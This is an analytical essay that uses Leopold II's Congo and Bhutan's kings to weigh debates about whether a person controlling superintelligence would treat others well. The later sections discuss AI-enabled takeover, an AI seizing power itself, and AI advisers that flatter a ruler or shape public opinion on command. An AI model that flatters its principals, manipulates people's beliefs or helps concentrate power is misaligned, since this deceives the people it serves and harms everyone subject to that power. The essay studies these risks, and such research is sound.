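### Rubber, hostages and severed hands

Leopold never visited the Congo. He presented his claim to it as a philanthropic project, and the European powers accepted the claim at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85. His government then declared that all "vacant" land, and everything that grew on it, belonged to the state. It taxed Africans in labour, reasoning that they therefore owned nothing it could tax.

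Demand for rubber rose sharply in the 1890s as factories began to make pneumatic tyres. Exports grew from about 30 tons in 1887 to about 5,000 tons in 1903, according to the Congo government's figures. A 1903 law set the labour tax at 40 hours a month, but in rubber districts the tax took up nearly all of a man's time. Years of tapping had used up the rubber near the villages, so a collector often walked for two days or more to find enough, slept in a makeshift shelter, and carried the rubber to a trading post. He then had two or three days at home before he had to go back.

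The way Leopold's agents were paid encouraged violence. Company agents received premiums on top of their salaries, and their directors received larger ones. Soldiers in the Force Publique, Leopold's army, had low wages and relied on commissions. Agents also posted armed African overseers, called sentries, in the villages. When a village delivered too little rubber, agents often locked up some of its women until the men made up the shortfall. Soldiers cut off the hands of people they had killed as proof to their officers that they had done their job, and sometimes cut off the hands of living people.

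The British government sent its consul up the river in 1903. *Report of the British Consul, Roger Casement* (Casement, 1904) describes a sentry who was holding eleven women so that their husbands would bring enough rubber on the next market day. Near Lake Mantumba, Casement saw a boy of 11 or 12 who had lost his right hand, and a young man whose hands soldiers had beaten off against a tree with rifle butts.

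Leopold responded in 1904 by appointing his own commission of inquiry, made up of three jurists. The commission confirmed most of the charges, according to *Abstract of the Report of the Commission of Enquiry*, a summary for English readers by Macalpine, the chairman of a Baptist missionary committee. It found that agents took hostages and flogged collectors, and that patrols sent to enforce the tax had killed people running away. The director of Abir, one of the rubber companies, told the commissioners that its sentries were "a necessary evil". Villagers killed or wounded 142 of Abir's sentries in the first seven months of 1905, and the commissioners took the attacks to be reprisals.

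Leopold had chosen the commissioners, so their findings against his government carry a lot of weight, more than their defence of it. They concluded that white men had never ordered the mutilation of living people, but Casement reported that white officers had accompanied the soldiers in both cases he saw. The published report left out the witnesses' testimony. The commissioners also accepted forced labour in principle and thought 40 hours a month was fair. Bevernage (2018) notes that some people have nevertheless called the report a true indictment of Leopold, and that proposals in the Belgian parliament cited it as evidence of his crimes as late as 2014.

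### How many people died

Nobody knows how many people died. *Atrocities in the Congo Free State*, a Wikipedia article, gives modern estimates of the fall in population that range from 1.2 million to 10 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody counted the population in 1885. Officials counted roughly 10 million people in the 1920s, so the estimated loss is 10 million if 20 million people lived there in 1885, but only 2 million if 12 million did.

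These estimates also include much more than killings. Epidemics, hunger and a falling birth rate reduced the population, and some people fled across the river to French territory. Casement remembered Lukolela having 5,000 people in 1887, but he found fewer than 600 there in 1903. The reasons people gave him included sleeping sickness and lack of food as well as forced labour. Bueno de Mesquita therefore treats the highest estimate of population loss as a number of killings when he says that as many as ten million "may have been killed".

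The causes are hard to separate because forced labour made hunger and disease worse. A man who spent most of the month in the forest could not clear land for crops, and hungry people on the move caught and spread disease.

### How many supporters a ruler needs

Bueno de Mesquita explains the difference between Belgium and the Congo with *selectorate theory*, which he developed with three colleagues. The *selectorate* is everyone who has some say in choosing the leader, and the *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate that the leader needs to stay in power. Leaders can reward their supporters with *private goods*, such as cash and well-paid posts, or with *public goods*, such as roads and safety, which benefit everyone.

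Suppose a ruler has a million francs to spend on keeping supporters loyal, and could use it to build a railway worth 50 francs to every person in the country. If the ruler needs 100 supporters, each could get 10,000 francs, and they would much rather have the cash. If the ruler needs 100,000 supporters, each could get only 10 francs, and they would rather have the railway. A ruler who needs 100,000 supporters therefore builds the railway, even without caring about the people who use it. Bueno de Mesquita says in *Dateline Congo* that good and bad government depend on "how many people a leader has to keep happy".

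Leopold had to satisfy a fairly large group in Belgium. In the Congo he needed only the officers, agents and soldiers who collected the rubber, and he could pay them out of what they collected. Bueno de Mesquita concludes that the real Leopold was the ruler of the Congo, because Leopold inherited the Belgian system but designed the Congolese one himself. On the theory's own assumptions, though, Leopold had the same values in both places, and a man who gave other people's welfare almost no weight would have behaved as he did in each.

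The theory fits Leopold well, although political scientists dispute the wider statistical evidence for it, partly because coalition size is hard to distinguish from democracy in general. Bueno de Mesquita's own charts use a standard democracy score to represent both.

The theory's predictions are more mixed for a controller, who would need no supporters at all. It assumes that leaders want first to stay in power, then to control as much of the country's wealth as possible. A controller would have achieved both, so the theory predicts little about what they would do next. They would have no soldiers to pay off with other people's labour, which removes one cause of the violence in the Congo, but they would also have no public to win over, which removes the main reason that self-interested leaders build railways and pass labour laws.

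The rest would depend on the controller's own wishes. Bueno de Mesquita accepts that some autocrats, such as Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew, are public-spirited. He thinks that most are not, and that many of those who want to help the poor have bad ideas about how to do it. A superintelligence could give a ruler better ideas, but it would not make the ruler want to help.

### Did cruelty ease as Leopold grew rich?

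Seth Herd argues that Leopold's agents abused people because the rubber trade made their labour valuable, and that a ruler whose machines could make everything would have no such reason. The next section covers his wider argument with the pseudonymous writer cousin_it.

Leopold's finances offer a partial test, because he went from near bankruptcy to enormous wealth while he owned the Congo.

| Years | Leopold's finances | What his agents did |
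|---|---|---|
| 1885–1890 | He spent most of his fortune on the Congo, and in 1890 Belgium lent him 25 million francs without interest | Collected ivory and forced people to carry loads |
| 1891–1895 | Rubber income began to grow, but he needed a second Belgian loan in 1895 | Claimed the rubber for the state, and enforced quotas with hostages and armed raids |
| 1896–1905 | He took at least 70 million francs from a single region, the Crown Domain | Used the same methods as exports soared |
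| 1906–1908 | He was still very rich, but foreign pressure was growing | Began some reforms before Belgium took over |

The figure for the Crown Domain, which Macalpine cites, is an estimate by Félicien Cattier, a professor in Brussels. It is nearly three times the loan that had rescued Leopold in 1890. If he had been cruel mainly because he was short of money, his agents should have lowered the quotas by about 1900. Instead he used the income to buy property and to pay for a triumphal arch in Brussels and a palace at Laeken that would cost 30 million francs. Macalpine writes that conditions in the Crown Domain were at least as bad as on the worst companies' land.

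Where abuses eased, Leopold's wealth was probably not the reason. Witnesses told the commission that the district around Lake Leopold II had improved a great deal, but a missionary who visited the area in 1903 had found large parts almost empty because people had died or run away. The commissioners also reported that armed raids had become rare in most districts. Macalpine attributes this to earlier raids, which had left few people willing to resist.

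This evidence counts against the idea that a ruler stops exploiting people once he has plenty of money. It is much weaker evidence against Herd, because the boom that made Leopold rich also raised the price of rubber. Each extra franc mattered less to him, but forced labour brought in many more francs. A fortune that left the price of rubber unchanged, such as a lottery prize, would be a better test. Unlike Leopold, a controller would gain nothing from forced labour at any level of wealth.

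Leopold also had a reason to extract rubber quickly. The 1890 loan gave Belgium the option of annexing the Congo after ten years, and an owner who may soon lose a forest has little reason to look after it. A permanent owner might have taken more care of the rubber vines and perhaps treated the people better.

The best evidence about how much Leopold cared is what his government neglected when helping would have cost little. Casement visited one district where the state's African workers had for many years had no hospital except three dilapidated mud huts. He found 17 people with sleeping sickness lying there in the dirt. A decent building would have cost very little compared with the seven million francs a year Leopold was getting from the Crown Domain. He may not have known about these huts, and his government did build a railway and suppress the Arab slave trade. Still, the hospital suggests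 a *w* so low that even a small expense was too much. A controller with a *w* that low might feed everybody if it cost nothing, but would not go to much trouble to do so.

Leopold cared a great deal about his reputation. He paid for newspaper articles in his defence, and in 1908 his staff spent days burning the Congo state's archives. The experiments on prestige found that people who want admiration have a reason to treat others well. But Leopold could get admiration in Brussels with money from the Congo, whose people his admirers never met.

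### Race and distance

Belgium and the Congo differed in more than accountability. Leopold and his officials considered Africans inferior. Even the commissioners, who were shocked by much of what they found, wrote that force was the only thing the Congolese understood. Leopold also lived thousands of miles from the people he was exploiting, so he could enjoy his new palace without seeing the hostages. Any of these differences might explain part of his conduct, and we cannot separate their effects by comparing only two countries.

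Bueno de Mesquita tries to rule out race as an explanation by looking at Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the same country from 1965 to 1997. Mobutu was Congolese, but he too relied on a small group of supporters, stole on a vast scale and had opponents tortured and killed. His record shows that a ruler can treat the Congolese terribly without being a white racist, but racism may still have affected how Leopold ruled. He might have treated Europeans less badly even if they had been equally powerless.

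The French colony across the river makes it harder to blame one-man rule for the abuses in Leopold's Congo. From 1899 France divided much of the colony among private companies, whose agents also used hostages and forced labour. French ministers answered to a parliament, but Africans had almost no say in electing it, and a ruler's accountability to one group may do little for another.

Comparing different parts of the Congo avoids some of these difficulties, since race and distance from Leopold were the same throughout. The commissioners received no complaints near Stanley Falls, where four companies had their headquarters, and two missionaries there said they were entirely satisfied with people's condition. On the Lulonga river, agents still used illegal force and armed sentries, and regularly flogged people. The commissioners thought that competition between buyers kept pay reasonable, while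 a company without rivals could do as it liked. They spent only four and a half months in Africa and may have missed abuses, but the pattern suggests that people were safer when they had somebody else to sell to, and a controller's subjects would have nobody else to turn to.

### A king who gave up his power

Jigme Singye Wangchuck became king of Bhutan in 1972, at 16. Bhutan is a small Buddhist kingdom in the Himalayas between India and China, and at the time it had no written constitution or political parties. Outside the country he is best known for the idea that a government should pursue "gross national happiness".

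In 1998 Jigme Singye Wangchuck dissolved his cabinet, let the National Assembly elect new ministers from candidates he nominated, and handed them the daily work of government. He also persuaded the assembly to take the power to remove a king by a two-thirds vote, although many members said they did not want it. He ordered work on a constitution in 2001 and abdicated in favour of his eldest son in December 2006, aged 51. Bhutanese voters elected their first government in March 2008. The constitution adopted that July requires kings to retire at 65 and allows a king to be removed if three quarters of parliament and then a majority of voters support it.

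The king could have kept nearly absolute power, but he decided to let other people overrule him. No army or crowd forced him to, and many Bhutanese asked him to stay. Giving up power is better evidence of benevolence than any gift of money, because abundance makes it easier to give away money but not power. Abundance doesn't explain his decision either, since the average income in Bhutan was under $1,000 a year in 1998.

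Security may not be the reason, though. His father had abolished serfdom, created the National Assembly in 1953, and in 1968 given it the power to remove the king. The assembly gave up that power soon after the father died. The son may have learned from him that a good king shares power. That would fit Inglehart's view that people form their basic values before adulthood.

The king may also have been thinking about his family's future. In nearby Nepal, a Maoist rebellion began in 1996, the king took full control of the government in 2005, and the country abolished the monarchy in 2008. Bhutan's royal family gave up power early and is still on the throne and very popular. If Bhutan's king foresaw this, he was generous partly because he could lose everything, a worry that a controller would not have. The king himself argued that a country should not depend on one person who holds power by birth.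 A controller who worried about a cruel or foolish heir could reach the same conclusion.

### The expulsion of the Lhotshampa

The Lhotshampa ("southerners") are Nepali-speaking and mostly Hindu people whose ancestors began to settle in southern Bhutan in the late nineteenth century. A law of 1958 had given many of them citizenship. In the 1980s the government tightened the rules and began to promote the culture of the Buddhist north:

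- The Citizenship Act of 1985 gave citizenship by birth only to people whose parents were both citizens. Others had to prove that they had lived in Bhutan by the end of 1958, or apply for naturalisation, which required long residence, fluency in Dzongkha (the national language) and no record of speaking against the king or country.
- In 1988 officials held a census in the south and often demanded a tax receipt from 1958 itself. They sorted people into seven categories, from genuine Bhutanese to non-nationals, and sometimes put members of one family into different categories.
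- In 1989 the king ordered everyone to wear northern dress in public places such as offices and schools, on pain of a fine or jail. The government also stopped teaching Nepali in schools.

Large protests broke out in the south in September 1990, and some protesters were violent. Soldiers arrested and tortured suspects, and the government closed schools and clinics in the area. Many refugees said officials had made them sign forms stating that they were leaving by choice. Within a few years about 100,000 people were living in camps in Nepal, equal to perhaps a sixth of Bhutan's population.

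The government said most of them were illegal immigrants or had left voluntarily, and that the king had toured the south to ask people to stay. In 2003 officials from Bhutan and Nepal published a joint check of about 12,000 people in one camp. They classed only 2.4% as Bhutanese who had been forced out, and about 70% as Bhutanese who had emigrated voluntarily. Even by this count, most people in the camp had been citizens. It is hard to believe that so many farmers chose to leave their land for bamboo huts in a refugee camp.

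### The fear of another Sikkim

The expulsion fits the view that rulers are cruel because they feel threatened. Sikkim, next to Bhutan, was another small Himalayan kingdom with a Buddhist royal family, and Nepali-speaking settlers had become the majority there. Protests against its king began in 1973. In 1975 Indian troops disarmed his guards, a referendum abolished the monarchy, and Sikkim became a state of India. Jigme Singye Wangchuck was 19 at the time and had been crowned the year before.

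Bhutan's king had real reasons to fear for his throne and his country's independence. Estimates of the Nepali-speaking share of Bhutan's population in the 1980s ranged from about a quarter to nearly half. From 1986 there was a violent campaign for a separate Nepali-speaking state in the nearby Indian district of Darjeeling, and in April 1990 crowds in Nepal forced their king to accept multiparty democracy. The protests in southern Bhutan began five months later.

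The timing also supports the claim about secure rulers. The king was harsh in 1990, when he felt threatened, and began giving up power in 1998, when the danger had mostly passed. His character presumably changed much less in those eight years than his situation did.

But the expulsion was one reason he was safer. With so many Lhotshampa gone, Bhutan could hold elections with little risk that Nepali-speaking voters would bring about another Sikkim. An election in 1990 might have been much riskier for the monarchy. The later generosity went mainly to the people who remained.

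Fear also doesn't explain what happened after the danger had passed. By 1998 the refugees were unarmed and living in camps in another country, and the king could have offered to take back at least those with old citizenship papers. Instead the government began to settle northerners on land the refugees had left. From 2007 other countries took in more than 110,000 of the refugees, most of whom went to the United States. Human Rights Watch reported in 2023 that Bhutan still held at least 37 political prisoners, most of them arrested decades earlier. Only the king can pardon them, and neither Jigme Singye Wangchuck nor his son has done so.

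The king may still have had something to fear, since the return of 100,000 people could plausibly have revived the old conflict. Releasing a few dozen ageing prisoners would not plausibly have done so.

### Comparing the two kings

Each king ruled under two sets of conditions, and the results do not follow a single rule:

| Ruler and place | Could the people affected resist him? | Did he have reason to fear them? | What he did |
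|---|---|---|---|
| Leopold in Belgium | Yes, through parliament and strikes | Somewhat | Accepted reforms |
| Leopold in the Congo | Only at terrible cost | Very little | Forced them to work, with many deaths |
| Jigme Singye Wangchuck and the Lhotshampa, around 1990 | Hardly | Yes | Drove many of them out |
| Jigme Singye Wangchuck and other Bhutanese, 1998–2008 | Hardly | Very little | Gave up power to them |

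Leopold was harsher to Congolese villagers he would never meet than to the Belgians, who could go on strike outside his palace, which suggests that threats were not the main cause of his cruelty. Threats better explain the cruelty in Bhutan. Leopold wanted people's labour, while the Bhutanese government wanted certain people gone. A controller would have neither motive if machines did all the work and no group could threaten him. To that extent, both cases support the argument that a ruler with nothing to fear or gain would avoid the worst cruelties of the past.

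The cases give less support to the idea that such a ruler would actively help people. Leopold's government left sick workers in mud huts when it could easily have afforded a hospital, and Bhutan's kings left old prisoners in jail though they posed no danger. In both cases the ruler had little to gain from the suffering but did not care enough to end it.

Jigme Singye Wangchuck disproves the claim that nobody with nearly absolute power ever gives it up willingly, but we can't infer from his case whether one such ruler in three would do the same, or one in 300. To estimate that, a researcher would have to list every ruler who was free to make the choice, including the obscure ones who stayed on the throne until they died, and count how many gave up power. Writers pick Leopold and Jigme Singye Wangchuck because they are extreme, so the average ruler is probably less cruel than Leopold and less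 willing to give up power than Jigme Singye Wangchuck.

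## The debate about controllers of superintelligence

Most writers in this debate agree that abundance would remove many of the usual reasons for cruelty, but they disagree about how a ruler would behave without those reasons.

Davidson is among the pessimists, although he grants that a world leader with material abundance has less reason to mistreat people. He compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI that takes over by itself, and leans towards thinking the person would be worse. Developers can reward an AI for good conduct throughout its training and monitor what it does, while evolution and everyday life often reward selfishness in people. Some people are also sadistic or vengeful, which he thinks is less likely in an AI. He is far from certain, partly because an AI's seizure of power would show that its training had gone badly wrong.

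Seth Herd, who writes about AI safety, is more hopeful. In 2026 he debated the question with cousin_it, and they revised their statements in response to each other for about ten rounds before publishing. Herd thinks that competing for power makes people worse but that secure power "probably purifies". If one powerful person gained and kept control of a superintelligence, Herd estimates a 90 to 99% chance of a good or very good outcome and a 1 to 10% chance of a truly horrible one. That leaves almost no probability for anything in between, such as a comfortable but stagnant world, which he thinks is unlikely to last.

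Herd says his guesses are unreliable and he would rather nobody built such an AI until people understand it better. He defends a single controller mainly because he thinks it is less dangerous than giving many people AI that can invent new weapons. Cousin_it replies that defences would improve along with weapons. That dispute is mostly about technology, and Herd could be right about it even if secure power did not improve a ruler's character.

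Surveys of values could support Davidson and Herd's view, but neither bases his argument on them. Herd relies mostly on general claims about human nature, though he says the psychological literature supports him indirectly.

### How security is supposed to improve a ruler

Herd starts from the idea that circumstances shape people's conduct, and eventually their character, more than most people assume. Many past rulers could expect death or torture, for themselves and their families, if they lost power, whereas a controller of superintelligence would have nothing like that to fear.

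He also thinks that ignorance caused much of the suffering under dictators. The party chief of Ryazan, a Soviet region, promised Khrushchev he would triple meat production. He slaughtered so many animals to meet the target that he crippled production for years, and killed himself when the truth came out. A loyal superintelligence would have told Khrushchev that the promise was absurd.

A secure and well-informed ruler would then have decades or centuries to think. Herd expects most people who reflected for that long to end up wanting others to be free and happy, while keeping plenty of resources for their own projects. He says most people would rather be remembered as a hero than a villain if both were equally easy.

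He uses "purify" to mean that a ruler's beliefs and values would become more consistent. This is good only if the ruler's better impulses already outweigh the worse ones. A ruler who likes people in general but despises one ethnic group could resolve the conflict by dropping the prejudice, or by deciding that the group doesn't count as people.

When a commenter doubted that rulers would make this kind of moral progress, Herd answered that he didn't expect anyone's values to change. He thought that an average person's existing values, backed by enough power and intelligence, would already produce good results. Unlike the argument about purification, this one depends only on generosity becoming less of a sacrifice, for which the evidence is better. But it supports a weaker conclusion, because a ruler whose values never change will be generous only when the sacrifice is small.

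### What one per cent would buy

Simple arithmetic shows how much a slightly kind ruler might give away. Suppose the ruler controls the entire economy and chooses how to divide it so as to maximise

*log(own share) + w × log(everyone else's share)*

Because of the logarithm, doubling a share adds the same amount of satisfaction however large the share is. In this formula, *w* is the weight the ruler gives to everyone else combined.

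If the ruler gives away a fraction *g*, the best choice is the point where giving a little more would cost the ruler exactly as much satisfaction as it added:

*1/(1 − g) = w/g, so g = w/(1 + w)*

The share a ruler gives away does not depend on the size of the economy. A ruler with a *w* of 0.01 gives away about 1% whether the country is poor or very rich. This roughly fits the American cash trial, where people who got $1,000 a month spent more on others but did not seem to give away a larger share.

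However, 1% of a huge economy is a lot of money. World output is now about $14,000 a year per person. If it grew a thousandfold and the population stayed the same, the ruler would have about $14 million a year per person to divide:

| Weight *w* on everyone else | Share given away | Yearly income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.1% | $1.3 million |
| 0.01 | 1.0% | $139,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | $14,000 |
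| 0.000001 | 0.0001% | $14 |
| 0 | 0% | $0 |

The best argument for optimism about controllers is that even a ruler who cared a hundred times as much about themselves as about the rest of humanity combined would give each family of four more than half a million dollars a year. The calculation doesn't require the ruler to become a better person.

The result could be even better if the ruler cared about each person separately, because the weights would add up. A weight of one billionth on each of eight billion people would make the ruler give away about 89% of everything. But most people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of people in need.

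Cousin_it thinks history shows that *w* is low at best. If people were as kind as Herd believes, he says, rich countries would already have ended the homelessness they could easily prevent. Herd can accept a low *w*, because he argues that even a small share would be enormous. The values in the last two rows of the table, however, would undermine his argument. If *w* were one in a million, the economy would have to grow a millionfold before people got even today's average income, and if it were zero, no amount of growth would help.

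The formula also includes only two uses for the ruler's wealth. Suppose there is a third, such as exploring other stars, and the ruler values it as much as personal consumption and in the same logarithmic way. The share that goes to other people then falls from 1% to 0.5%, which is still $70,000 per person.

A project that never becomes less worthwhile is more dangerous. If the ruler thinks the thousandth star system is as good as the first, every extra dollar spent on exploration is worth as much as the one before. The ruler will then spend on people only until another dollar would do more for the project. That point stays the same as the economy grows, so people get a fixed sum and the project gets the rest. Whether the fixed sum is $100,000 or $10 depends on how much the ruler cares about the project.

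The ruler might also prefer other beings to existing people. Cousin_it asks why a ruler with resources to spare would spend them on us, "with all our imperfections", when he could create new creatures he liked better. Suppose the ruler wants happy minds to exist and doesn't care whether they are human. If an artificial mind costs a hundredth as much to keep happy as a human does, he would spend his whole charitable budget on artificial minds. He could have a *w* of 0.5 and give away a third of the economy, yet leave existing people with nothing.

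In reply to TsviBT's conjecture, described below, a commenter wrote that most people wouldn't replace their loved ones with improved versions even if they could. That is probably true and should protect the ruler's friends and family, but it offers less protection to the several billion people the ruler has never met.

### People whom nobody needs

Cousin_it argues that rulers have usually treated people worse when they had more power over them, as Leopold II did in the Congo. Herd replies that Leopold wanted rubber, while a controller of superintelligence would not need anybody's labour. Cousin_it then points out that the early United States did not need Native Americans' labour either, and that this did not protect them.

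Herd replies that Americans wanted Native Americans' land, whereas a controller could get land and everything else without taking it from anyone. This answer is fair for farmland but weaker for a holy city or a favourite stretch of coast, which machines can't duplicate. Still, a ruler who wanted a few such places could move people out and compensate them lavishly, which would be bad but much better than what happened to Native Americans.

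Herd's own example is the last decades of serfdom in Russia, which he says he knows about only from asking AI models. On his account, nobles exploited their serfs mostly for money, treated them worst when facing ruin, and were seldom sadistic. They could have made serfs' lives much better by giving up a fairly small amount of comfort, and mostly didn't. He takes this as a sign that they gave the serfs little weight, but more than none. That would put them somewhere in the middle of the table, where a thousandfold increase in wealth makes a great difference.

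Other writers think it would be a disaster for ordinary people if they were no longer useful. Drago and Laine (2025) compare a future economy run by AI with an oil state in *The intelligence curse*. Governments and companies have paid for schools, wages and welfare partly because they needed capable workers. In his own essay, *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago argues that powerful actors whose revenue comes from AI will stop this spending because they will get no return on it.

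Drago and Herd agree that a controller would gain nothing by investing in people. Herd infers that the controller's treatment of them would depend wholly on the controller's preferences, which Herd thinks are mostly decent. Drago expects spending on people to stop because nothing would force it to continue. Oil monarchies give some support to both views, because they spend heavily on citizens whose labour they hardly need but have also had to worry about unrest. If Kuwait's rulers provided free housing out of both generosity and fear of unrest, a controller would have only generosity as a motive to do the same.

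Inglehart, whose theory of security is the main source of hope in the survey research, worried about AI. In the last chapter of *Cultural Evolution*, "The coming of artificial intelligence society", he expects automation to make most people less secure. Machines would replace lawyers and doctors as well as factory workers, and the gains would go to a small group at the top unless governments redistributed them.

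On Inglehart's theory, frightened people rally behind strong leaders, so an AI boom that put many people out of work could help a would-be controller win support. Inglehart also blames rising inequality for insecurity and for democracy's retreat in rich countries, and thinks democracy might start to spread again if that trend were reversed. A controller's subjects, unlike voters, could only ask for that reversal. A ruler with a *w* of 0.01 would keep 99% of everything, and people living on $139,000 a year might not feel that their survival was safe if the ruler could stop the money at any time.

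### Imposed beliefs and obedient advisers

A ruler can mean well and still do great harm. Cousin_it imagines one who wants to help everybody but holds a rigid ideology or religion, and who orders conversion therapy for gay people or tries to create a "New Soviet Man". More concern for other people would not prevent this and might make it worse. A ruler who believed that sinners go to hell, for example, would have reason to force them to repent in order to save them.

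Herd expects such projects to fade. He says that critics would still call the ruler a tyrant and a buffoon, and that the ruler would almost certainly ask the superintelligence whether they had a point. He thinks basically good people would allow free speech, because controlling what others think is so obviously wrong. A ruler who heard good criticism over centuries, with no reason to fear it, would probably learn something from it.

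This reply works only if the adviser is honest, and cousin_it doubts that rulers would accept an honest adviser. He argues that rulers have always wanted yes-men, and cites the American government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict what officials do with it. A ruler with a flattering AI might come to see other people as less important and less real.

Herd has two answers. First, a superintelligence must be very good at telling truth from fiction, or it couldn't invent anything, so it would not flatter the ruler by accident. Second, the ruler would have to ask for flattery and would remember asking, whereas ordinary self-deception works because people don't notice themselves doing it.

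The first answer covers only what the machine knows. It could still flatter the ruler, just as a courtier can praise the king's poems while knowing they are bad. The second answer is better, but people do knowingly arrange to hear only one side, for instance by choosing a newspaper. Herd concedes in a footnote that leaders tend to acquire sycophants and avoid people who raise painful questions, and that this would lead them to tell the AI to be sycophantic.

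Even an honest AI adviser would have to choose what to bring up. One commenter suggests that it could nudge a ruler towards Herd's broadly liberal views by pointing out contradictions, but could just as truthfully say that the ruler would be happier after reading Confucius or becoming a Christian. A ruler who talked to the same brilliant adviser every day for 50 years would probably end up with views that depended heavily on how its developers had trained it.

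Forethought, the research organisation that published Davidson's paper, is also doubtful about reflection. Its *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that people with superintelligent advice might deliberately avoid any reflection that threatened their identity, ideology or self-interest. It compares people with slightly different values to people walking in slightly different directions, who will be close together after a mile but far apart after a hundred. People who agree about most things today might therefore not agree after long reflection. For similar reasons, Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* rejects the argument that current moral agreement and past moral progress show that people's values will converge.

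Forethought adds that much of that progress came from people without rights who organised and built coalitions. British suffragettes, for example, pressured the government instead of waiting for cabinet ministers to reflect. Under a controller, people could still make the same arguments but could no longer pressure the ruler into listening.

### Comfort and the wish to be admired

One commenter on the debate thought safety might make a ruler lazy, because people usually work on their character when something feels wrong with their lives, and often only after entertainment has failed to distract them. A superintelligence could supply better distractions forever. The commenter asked readers to imagine a three-year-old who gets everything they ask for, faces only the difficulties they request, and matures only if they ask to. Few parents would expect that child to become a good adult.

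Although the comparison is unfair to adults, who already know that flattery and sweets are bad for them, it does show why time alone may not be enough. Herd hopes that a ruler who lives for centuries will eventually want to think hard about right and wrong, even if the chance in any one year is small. But the same commenter points out that the ruler could make some other strange request first, which might permanently remove that chance.

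Suppose that each year the ruler has a 1% chance of beginning serious moral reflection and a 3% chance of doing something that permanently rules it out, such as having the AI remove all self-doubt from the ruler's brain. The chance that reflection comes first is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%, and a longer life does not improve it. The two rates are invented, but the calculation shows that optimists need permanent mistakes to be much less likely each year than reflection. Herd argues for this only briefly, on the grounds that a ruler who limited their own future choices would be giving up freedom.

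Another commenter noted that many people who are already safe from violence and hunger are still anxious, mostly about what others think of them, and that a dictator might feel the same and try to control the culture to stay admired. Herd called this a good point but replied that worrying about one's reputation is far milder than worrying that rebels will torture one's family, and that the simplest way to be liked is to give people what they want.

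This reply is reasonable for a ruler who wants to be popular, and it fits the experiments in which leaders who wanted respect treated their groups well. But Herd then said that a ruler could instead have the AI make everybody think highly of him, and that this need not be very harmful in itself. In his main statement, he had called direct control of people's thinking obviously evil. If a ruler as decent as Herd expects might come to see mind control as convenient and harmless, free speech is less safe than his argument requires.

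### Who would win control

The debate so far has mostly been about an average person, who is unlikely to become the controller. Davidson thinks that anyone who seizes the world for a small group is likely to be self-obsessed and to have *dark triad* traits, which psychologists define as narcissism, ruthless manipulation and a lack of empathy. People vary enormously in kindness, so a ruler from among the least kind could be very bad.

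He adds, however, that whether someone seizes power depends more on how much they respect laws and other people's freedom than on what they ultimately want. A person might break every rule to take over and then try to cure malaria. Seizing power is therefore weaker evidence that someone is cruel, but stronger evidence that they won't accept limits.

Herd agrees that competition favours bad people and makes them worse, but he thinks the powerful are only modestly worse than average. Many people gain power because others find them trustworthy. He also points out that the powerful usually care for their children and pets. But many brutal rulers have loved their dogs, so this shows only that the powerful can be kind to somebody, as nearly everyone can.

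Herd thinks that truly malevolent people, those who want others to suffer, make up less than 1% of humanity. Suppose the share is one in 200. In the invented contest described earlier, where ruthless contenders are twice as likely to survive each of five rounds, the chance of a malevolent winner would rise from 0.5% to about 14%, which is above Herd's range of 1 to 10%. With three rounds it would be about 4%, which is within his range. His estimate could therefore be right, but it depends on malevolence being only a moderate advantage, and nobody has measured how large the advantage is.

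Cousin_it is more worried about a contest that never ends. If several controllers compete, those who use resources to help ordinary people have fewer left for winning, so the controllers who care least about people will tend to survive. Herd expects such a period to be short, and says that even 1% of a fast-growing economy would make people richer than ever. Cousin_it answers that competition can consume any amount of wealth. Both describe rulers who are not yet safe, so their exchange does not show how security would change a ruler. However, a controller who emerged from such a contest would probably have had little practice at being generous.

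### Putin with everything he wants

In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka (2026) claims that a future built on Putin's *coherent extrapolated volition* would probably be good, and much better than an empty universe or one shaped by the values of an AI with no human guidance. Putin's coherent extrapolated volition is roughly what he would want if he could learn any fact, become wiser, and think for as long as he liked.

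Part of Habryka's reasoning is similar to that of Bueno de Mesquita, whose popular book *The Dictator's Handbook* he mentions. A ruler who depends on a few cronies has to pay them off and crush rivals to survive. Habryka thinks Putin probably does not enjoy faking elections for its own sake, and so would stop if he were safe. Habryka also argues that people reach the top of such governments mainly because they are competent, and that everybody exaggerates how wicked foreign leaders are. In his view, Putin has friends, loves some people and presumably wants his country to flourish.

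Habryka accepts that some people hate their enemies enough to torture them for ever. But each enemy is only one person. For that suffering to outweigh all the good in a vast civilisation, the ruler would have to create trillions of copies of the enemy, which is a very odd thing to want.

The commenters attacked this from several directions:

- *Domination.* Thane Ruthenis replied that many people enjoy terrorising others, which is different from enjoying their respect. Habryka thinks that this is rare, and puts the chance that Putin actively enjoys torture at about 3%.
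- *Hatred.* Another commenter described hatred as a compulsion, in which each injury to the enemy brings a moment's relief and then a need for more. Such a ruler might realise that calm reflection would lead to mercy, and so refuse to reflect in that way. Habryka answers that few people would endorse a compulsion like this once they saw it clearly.
- *Fanaticism.* A religious zealot may want sinners to burn. Habryka expects beliefs like this to dissolve as the zealot learns more. Ruthenis thinks that the wish to see bad people suffer could outlast the belief in God that first justified it.
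- *Selfishness.* A ruler might store nearly all the universe's resources to prolong his own life, and keep a small court at his mercy. The good in such a future would then be as small as the terror. Habryka replies that most people want children and grandchildren, and that descendants would eventually fill the space.

One proposal was that a sadist really wants a feeling, which technology could provide without a victim. Habryka mostly rejected this, although it would help his case. Many people want their wishes to actually come true and would refuse a machine that only made them feel that they had, and a sadist might refuse it too.

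Safety does very little to restrain a sadist or a fanatic. It removes the need to hurt people for self-protection, but sadists hurt people without needing to, and zealots do it for religious reasons. One commenter argued that safety makes rulers worse, because someone seeking power has to seem sane and a secure ruler does not. The commenter cited Stalin and the Kim dynasty as rulers who became more brutal and strange as the checks on them disappeared. That agrees with the research on dictators who escape their allies' control, although none of these men was ever free of fear.

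How much a small risk matters depends on how bad the worst outcome is. If a good future is worth +1 and human extinction 0, a gamble with a 90% chance of a good future and a 10% chance of a horrible one is better than extinction only if the horrible future is less than nine times as bad as the good one is good. With a 1% chance of a horrible future, the limit is 99 times. Some people who broadly accept Herd's probabilities could therefore reject his conclusion. One of Habryka's commenters would rather have no new future than a paradise in which a single person is tortured for as long as physics allows.

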